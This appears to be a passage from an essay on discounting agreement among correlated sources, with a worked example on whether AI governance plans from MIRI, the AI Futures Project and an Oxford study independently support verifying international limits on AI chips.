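The main objection to worst-case rules is that they discard information. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that when they forecast a one-third chance of rain, it rains on a third of those days. The first forecasts a one-third chance for the first two thirds of a period and a two-thirds chance after that. The second forecasts a two-thirds chance for the first third of the period and a one-third chance after that.

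The second forecaster's record implies that it rained on two thirds of the days in the first stretch. The first forecaster's record implies that it rained on only a third of the days in the first two stretches combined, so it can't have rained at all in the middle one, and it must then have rained on two thirds of the days in the last. Someone deciding whether to prepare for rain makes the right choice on 78% of days using both forecasts, compared with 67% using only one. Guo and colleagues show that a rule built from such patterns is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single forecaster. But the rule needs a long series of forecasts, and each AI plan's author has made only one judgment on most of the questions that matter.

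Other worst-case criteria discard even more of what the experts say. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) measures a rule by its regret, which is its extra squared error compared with someone who knows exactly how the experts' information is related. If two experts can be correlated in any way, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret (0.25) is to always answer 50%. If their information is independent given the truth, a simple formula keeps the regret below 0.0226. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) proves that even if each of two experts also predicts the other's answer, no rule has lower worst-case regret than simply following the first expert.

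Assuming the worst therefore makes most sense for a rule that many people will follow and that must not fail badly. For someone who only wants to know what to believe, it gives a lower bound rather than an estimate.

### Limiting how bad the worst can be

The agency that De Oliveira and colleagues describe fixes its rule before it sees any patients. A reader of AI plans has already seen the answers, so a worst case that allows any form of dependence among the sources is useless to her. Nine sources could each be right 70% of the time and yet all say yes together only when the claim is false, in which case a unanimous yes would prove the claim wrong.

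Levy and Razin (2020), in *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures*, avoid this by limiting the correlations a decision-maker considers. They require the probability of any combination of answers and truth to be within a chosen factor *a* of what independence would imply. The possible odds on a yes-or-no claim then run from the odds under independence divided by *a*² to those odds multiplied by *a*², and a cautious person acts on the lowest.

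Nine unanimous sources at p = 0.7 give odds of 2,050 to 1 if they are independent. With the limit set at a = 10, the lowest possible odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%. Two sources give independent odds of 5.4 to 1, and the same limit would leave a reader who relies on the lowest odds close to certain that the claim is false. A fixed limit therefore makes people cautious with few sources and confident with many. Levy and Razin see this in the ratings of complex mortgage bundles before the 2008 financial crisis. As a bundle grows, its rating comes to depend almost entirely on the calculation that ignores correlation, even if the analysts considered a range of correlated scenarios.

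The limit a is hard to choose because the value needed rises steeply with the number of sources. With a 20% chance of a common source, two sources are both wrong 13% of the time, instead of 9% if they were independent, and a = 1.5 allows for this. Nine sources are all wrong 6% of the time instead of 0.002%, which takes a limit of about 3,000. The limit of 10 therefore excludes a case that should worry a reader of nine plans, while a limit of 3,000 permits almost any belief. Levy and Razin's framework lets a grow with the number of sources, but it doesn't determine how fast.

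### The value that would change the decision

Break-even analysis starts from the decision. Suppose a reader would act on nine plans only if they were worth at least three independent ones. Setting 9/(1 + 8ρ) equal to 3 gives ρ = 0.25, so the plans fall short if ρ is higher. In general, n sources are worth fewer than m independent ones once ρ exceeds

(n/m − 1)/(n − 1)

She can now compare 0.25 with her range for ρ. If she thinks ρ lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the plans fall short, and she doesn't need a more precise estimate. If her range is 0.03 to 0.77, the comparison doesn't settle the question, but she only needs to find out whether ρ is above or below 0.25.

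The break-even value also varies with the kind of dependence. The next table gives the highest ρ at which nine unanimous sources, each right 70% of the time, still bring a reader from even odds to the confidence she needs.

| Confidence needed | Effective-number shortcut | Beta model | Common-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.008 |

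If the nine sources' errors come from hard questions, their agreement still supports 90% confidence at a correlation of 0.3, but if the errors come from copying, a 2% chance that all of them copied is enough to bring that confidence below 90%. For someone who needs 90%, finding out whether all nine could be repeating one judgment therefore matters more than estimating the correlation more precisely.

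Levy and Razin's limit also has a break-even value, which is about a = 15. Below that, even the lowest possible odds, 2,050/a², are above 9, which corresponds to a probability above 90%.

Break-even analysis needs no probabilities for ρ and often settles the question quickly, but it doesn't show how likely ρ is to be above or below the break-even value. When that value falls inside the range for ρ, the reader has to go back to averaging, find a source from outside the group, or choose a reversible step.

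### Reporting the discount

"These nine plans are worth about two" hides most of what a reader needs to judge the discount. A better report gives a range, the structure it assumes and the value that would overturn the conclusion. For the nine sources above, with ρ equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, it could read as follows:

- The agreement raises confidence from 50% to 72% if the dependence comes from a common source, and to 81% if it comes from differences in difficulty.
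- The best source alone would give 70%.
- Anyone who claims 90% must believe that ρ is below 0.36, or below 0.02 if copying is the cause.

This assumes that each source is right 70% of the time. The report should state that assumption too, so that a reader who disagrees can change it and see how the result changes.

### The same discount for sceptics

People who reject the plans can share causes too. Several critics may rely on the comparison between AI and electricity, and if AI spreads much faster than electricity did, they will all be wrong. Critics are also a selected group, since people rarely write rebuttals of plans they find convincing. If ten commentators repeat Krier's charge that AI safety has a monoculture problem, a reader should count them roughly as she would ten plans that repeat MIRI.

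Suppose nine plans support a claim and four critics reject it. Each is right 70% of the time, errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.4, and the two camps are independent. As a rough shortcut, the effective number treats the nine plans as 2.1 independent sources and the four critics as 1.8, which raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 57%. If she discounted only the plans, she would weigh 2.1 sources against 4 and end at 17%. If she discounted neither side, she would end at 99%.

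Equal treatment means applying the same tests to both camps, though the results may differ. If the four critics came from different fields and their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as 3.1 independent sources, and the reader would end at 31%. But she would need evidence of that independence, such as separate data or reasoning that doesn't lead back to the same essay. The critics' disagreement with the plans shows that they didn't copy the plans, but they could still have copied one another.

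## A worked discount for agreement on verifying AI limits

MIRI's draft agreement, Plan A and the Oxford study of verification all support the working claim that rival states could verify limits on AI by tracking chips and auditing data centres. If the three texts were independent and each had a 65% chance of being right, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of (0.65/0.35)³, or 6.4, and would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 86%. The 65% is a shaky assumption, but the texts' independence is easier to investigate, because author lists, acknowledgements and the authors' remarks show some of the ties between the texts.

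### Documented ties

Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, used to do AI safety research at MIRI, according to the AI Futures Project. MIRI also influenced the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. On the scenario's *About Us* page, the team singles out David Abecassis for early ideas and feedback, and says he wrote an alternative branch of the story. Abecassis later co-wrote MIRI's agreement with three other people.

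MIRI's agreement thanks ten people by name for feedback on earlier versions, and five of them have a link to *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Larsen co-wrote it, and the other three appear in its acknowledgements. Kokotajlo and Larsen later wrote Plan A with four co-authors, so at least two of the six had commented on MIRI's agreement before they published their own plan.

MIRI adds that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse its views, and these two clearly don't share all of them. Plan A rejects a decades-long halt as its first choice, though a member of the AI Futures Project told one reader that a full shutdown is a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". An acknowledgement on its own is weak evidence of a tie. The *AI 2027* team thanks nearly 80 people, including Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. Treating them all as dependent sources would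 leave few people to consult. The tie between MIRI and the AI Futures Project is stronger because it includes a former employee, early ideas and comments in both directions.

Author lists can also hide ties. Scott Alexander was a listed co-author of *AI 2027*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes him as a part-time volunteer on it. Plan A includes some of his writing but does not list him as an author. He explains on Astral Codex Ten that he wrote less this time and that he and the team wanted him to be free to discuss the plan as he liked. A reader who relied on the title page would mistake his enthusiastic introduction to Plan A for an outside review.

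*AI 2027* thanks Ryan Greenblatt for feedback, and he later co-wrote Plan A while he was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. If Redwood later published a plan that relied on chip audits, it would not be outside confirmation of Plan A. Dean and Halstead, who also co-wrote Plan A, were both fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but that connection doesn't change the count because the plan's six authors already count as one source.

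Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised drafts of Plan A and helped improve them. He then published a critique arguing that readers can't easily tell which of its parts are goals and which are there for realism. He also doubted its fast economic growth and its picture of a race with China. His dissent is more informative than his praise would have been, since people who help with a text tend to think well of it. But these objections are not about whether inspectors could find chips, so they don't count as a vote on the working claim.

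Citations add a little more evidence of links between the plans. MIRI cites a 2024 report on secure chips from the Center for a New American Security to support its view that inspectors will probably need physical access to chips. Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, is also among the people the *AI 2027* team thanks. Missing citations can matter too. After Plan A came out, Dan Hendrycks complained that its scheme for deterring cheats by threatening their computing power did not mention the similar idea that he, Schmidt and Wang had published. He said he had told the team this before the release. Whoever is right about the credit, a reference list would not have revealed that contact.

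Some of the apparent support for the claim is repetition from the same source. Alexander defends Plan A's chip tracking again in Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report his view that verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters sits in large data centres that owners could declare. He estimates that the first verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars. The 99% does not independently confirm Plan A's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because both numbers come from the same team and they measure different things.

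### What the documents leave open

It is unclear from the acknowledgements what anyone commented on. Kokotajlo and Larsen may have worked through MIRI's section on finding hidden chips, or commented only on its politics. Abecassis's early ideas for *AI 2027* may have had nothing to do with verification. These details matter because the working claim is about inspections, not about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

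The two teams may also have started from the same estimates of how many chips exist and where they are, in which case one bad estimate could have misled both. MIRI says it used language models for background research and drafting, with humans reviewing all the final text. If the other teams used similar models for research, the same false detail could have reached several of them without any contact between authors.

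The AI Futures Project names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" as its main supporters. Outsiders cannot check whether that donor also funds another plan, although a shared funder would be a weaker tie between plans than a shared draft.

Differences within a team are mostly hidden from readers. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) says that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain about such projects. Plan A presents a single best guess, so readers can't tell whether its six authors split five to one or evenly. Separate estimates from each author would be useful, and the team could publish them without new research.

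The biggest gap in the calculation is whether the Oxford study is independent of the two plans. It does not campaign for one treaty, which is a reason to treat it as separate. But few people specialise in verifying AI limits, and they are likely to work together. A reader can compare the study's author list and acknowledgements with those of the two plans. If anyone who wrote either plan also helped write the study, it belongs in their group.

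### Two ways to group the texts

One way is to group the documents by the connections between their authors. Plan A and MIRI's agreement then form one group, because their authors commented on each other's work, and the Oxford study forms another. This grouping makes sense if the most likely mistakes are ones that colleagues pass on, such as a wrong chip count or an overestimate of what whistleblowers would report.

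The other way is to group the texts by their grounds. This puts all three together, because they share the assumption that the most advanced AI will keep needing large concentrations of chips. Alexander concedes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, deals that don't require trust become impossible.

Treating the two plans as one source is harsh, though. A person can accept that advanced AI needs many chips and still doubt that inspectors could tell what the chips are doing. The plans also respond in nearly opposite ways to the risk that better algorithms will make small clusters of chips dangerous. MIRI would restrict research into such algorithms. Plan A would open nearly all AI research to public view and try to steer developers towards gains from bigger training runs. One commenter on Plan A objected that publishing research could spread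 the algorithm that would defeat chip tracking. If the two teams had simply copied each other, they would probably not disagree about this.

Which grouping is better depends on how verification would fail, and nobody knows that, so the choice is a judgment call. The time limit in the working claim gives some reason to group by people, because the need for computing power is less likely to collapse over a few years than over a few decades.

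### The discounted numbers

In the next table, p is still 0.65 for every text, and the reader starts at even odds. Texts in the same group count as one judgment. The rows with a common source give the chance that all the judgments are copies of a single judgment.

| Structure | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent texts | 6.41 | 86% |
| Plan A adopts MIRI's answer half the time, Oxford study independent | 4.22 | 81% |
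| Two groups: Plan A with MIRI, and the Oxford study | 3.45 | 78% |
| Three texts, 20% chance of a common source | 3.35 | 77% |
| Two groups, 20% chance of a common source | 2.79 | 74% |
| One group | 1.86 | 65% |

The answer is 78% if one of Plan A and MIRI's agreement repeats the other, and 86% if they are fully independent. Finding out who commented on whose draft can therefore change the answer by at most about nine percentage points. Whether the Oxford study is separate matters more, since moving it into the same group lowers the answer from 78% to 65%.

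The row with two groups and a 20% chance of a common source seems the most reasonable single choice, because it allows for both the personal contacts that link the two plans and the possibility that the premise about computing power misleads everyone. The 20% is a guess, but at 40% the reader would end at 71% instead of 74%.

Counting texts carelessly would distort the result much more than choosing the wrong row. Someone who ignored how authors use their words could add *Superintelligence Strategy*, Amodei's essays and a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, for a total of six texts that mention verification or chip tracking with approval. If the six were independent, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 41 and raise the reader's probability to 98%. If they formed three independent groups, the ratio would be 6.4 and the probability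 86%. With a 20% chance of a common source, the ratio would be 2.7 and the probability 73%, lower than for three texts because agreement among six makes copying more likely. If all six were one source, the ratio would be 1.9 and the probability 65%.

The careless reader thinks she has about a 1 in 42 chance of being wrong. On the more careful counts, the chance is between about 1 in 7 and 1 in 3, which could easily change how much a government should be willing to risk on the claim.

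### Which input matters most

To see which assumption the answer depends on most, start from the two groups that give 78% and change one input at a time.

| Input | Value behind the 78% | Changed to | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of each group | 0.65 | 0.8 | 94% |
| | | 0.55 | 60% |
| | | 0.4 | 31% |
| Number of independent groups | 2 | 3 | 86% |
| | | 1 | 65% |
| Chance of a common source | 0% | 20% | 74% |
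| How often doubters write a plan for each time a believer does | 1 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Reader's starting probability | 50% | 20% | 46% |

Competence changes the answer most, even though the plausible range for the number of groups runs from complete dependence to complete independence. The starting probability also matters a lot, but it reflects what the reader believed before reading any of the texts and doesn't affect how much weight their agreement deserves.

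The row about doubters shows the effect of the entry condition. If people who think verification is hopeless write treaty plans only a tenth as often as people who believe in it, the factor for the group of two plans falls from 1.86 to 1.13. Almost all the remaining evidence then comes from the Oxford study, because that study would have been worth publishing even if its answer had been negative.

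Members of the Plan A team have impressive records as forecasters. Eli Lifland is second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. These records are good reasons to listen to them about how fast AI will improve, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether inspectors could catch a government that hides chips. That judgment requires knowledge of smuggling, espionage and how officials behave. Alexander uses his historical examples, the START and New START arms treaties and the nuclear deal with Iran, mostly to judge how long an agreement would last, not how well its inspectors would detect cheating.

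No state has ever verified a limit on another's AI training, so one might suspect that each plan is more likely to be wrong than right on this question. If each plan has a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.4), every additional independent plan that agrees would make the claim less likely, and three would lower its probability to 23%. Dependence would weaken this effect, because three plans from a single group would count as one and leave the probability at 40%.

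But novelty alone does not justify a value that low. If the authors were guessing, p would be 0.5 and their agreement would have no effect. Agreement would lower confidence only if something made authors more likely to endorse verification when it is impossible than when it is possible. Wanting a treaty would not do that, since an optimist endorses verification in both cases. Suppose each group would say yes 90% of the time if verification is possible and 80% of the time if it isn't. Each yes then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and the two together move the reader from 50% to 56%. For someone who distrusts these authors, 56% is more defensible than 31%.

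She might instead think there is a one-in-four chance that the question misleads the whole field. Suppose each group is right 35% of the time if it does and 75% if it doesn't, which still averages 65%. The two groups' agreement then brings her confidence to 75%, only slightly less than before. If the chance is one in two, the groups' average competence drops to 55% and their agreement brings her confidence to only 59%. So the possibility of a trick question lowers her confidence only slightly if average competence stays the same, but a lower average reduces it a lot.

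### What a plan from a separate origin would add

Suppose a fourth text agreed with the claim, was right 65% of the time, and was written by people with no ties to the other three. It would multiply the odds by 1.86 and raise the reader's confidence from 78% to 86%. If it disagreed, her confidence would fall back to 65%. Another text by someone in the AI Futures Project's circle who accepted the team's verdict without checking it would leave her confidence at 78%.

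IFP is a candidate, but its recommendation is narrower than the working claim. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Someone who doubted that these measures would work could still support preparing them. If IFP had a 90% chance of making this recommendation when verification is possible and a 75% chance when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the reader's confidence that verification is possible rises from 78% to 81%.

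Agreement from authors who have a reason to disagree would be worth much more. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on threats of sabotage, so a reader might expect them to be sceptical about treaties. If they would endorse the working claim 50% of the time when it is true but only 15% of the time when it is false, their endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and would raise the reader's confidence in the claim to 92%. They haven't endorsed it. They list adapting verification as AI evolves among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear point at which they are solved, though they class adding location features to chips as a tame technical problem.

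A person whose verdict is not independent can also supply new evidence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, praises Plan A's proposal to open up AI research. This does not count as independent agreement, because the essay is a response to the plan. But the author had recently run an assessment of several AI companies, and describes how it went. METR had to justify each question in advance. The companies' answers went through lawyers and communications staff, and the companies could then redact what METR published. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material.

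The author uses this experience to argue for full transparency. For the working claim, it is first-hand evidence that audits give much weaker assurance when the inspected organisation decides what the inspector may see. It also partly weakens the claim, since a government would have more to hide than a company. Discarding the essay because it follows Plan A would mean losing this evidence, which is the most useful thing in it.

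Chinese arms-control specialists would be especially valuable as separate sources, perhaps more valuable than any other AI plan, because the working claim requires each government to be able to check the other. A reader could count their answers at full weight if the specialists had not read the three texts before giving their views.

### Do origins matter to whether a claim is true?

A defender of Plan A could object that none of this bears on whether verification is possible. Larsen may have first heard about chip tracking at MIRI, but that would not make chips easier to hide. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a well-known mistake in reasoning.

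The objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to the discount, which reduces the weight given to the number of agreeing plans and leaves the strength of their arguments unchanged. If Plan A and MIRI's agreement turned out to have identical text on verification, their argument would be as good as before, but the reader would count it once instead of twice. As long as p is above one half, the discount can't lower her confidence below the 65% that a single source would justify, so it gives her no reason to think the claim is false.

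The same principle applies to critics. The commenter who warned that a more efficient algorithm could defeat limits on big data centres has no obvious credentials in the thread. That is a reason to give the commenter's word little weight, but not to ignore the argument, which MIRI's researchers also make. A charge of "monoculture" is a fair answer only to a claim that many people agree, not to an argument.

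### Why not just read the arguments?

Counting how many texts agree is often a waste of time when the texts are public, because readers can check the claims themselves. Anyone can confirm that a few companies control the supply of AI chips by looking up who designs them (Nvidia and Huawei, for example) and who makes them (TSMC, Intel and SMIC). It is also easy to see why a data centre that uses as much electricity as a power station produces would be hard to hide. Once a reader has checked such a claim, learning that three texts agree on it should barely change her confidence in it.

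Other steps are harder for a lay reader to check, even if she can follow the arguments about them. The estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips depends on customer records she can't see and on how well intelligence agencies work. Whether inspectors could tell what a chip is doing is an engineering problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that physical inspections to locate chips could start immediately, but that they require access to the data centres. As an alternative, it discusses a mechanism on the chip that reports its location remotely. MIRI warns that such remote methods are at an early stage and that an owner could evade them by not updating the chip's software.

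She has to rely on testimony for these steps, so the discount applies. Suppose the working claim needs four things to be true. She has checked two of them and is 95% sure of each. She relies on the texts for the other two, tracing existing chips and monitoring their use, and starts at 50% on each. If the four are independent, her starting probability for the whole claim is 0.95² × 0.5², or about 23%.

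With the texts in two groups, she reaches 78% on each unchecked step and 54% on the whole claim. If she treated the three texts as independent, she would reach 86% and 68%. If she treated them as one source, she would reach 65% and 38%. The last two results for the whole claim differ by 30 percentage points, compared with 21 when she applied the discount once to the claim as a whole. Errors in counting independent sources build up when a conclusion depends on several steps that she can't check.

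Reading also helps her choose the right discount, which may differ from step to step. On tracing existing chips, the Plan A team has published a calculation in a supplement on covert projects, and MIRI has a separate appendix on ways to find chips. If the two use different data, she could count them as two sources on that step. On monitoring what chips do, both teams may be drawing on the same small body of engineering work, and she should count them as one source until she has checked whether they do.
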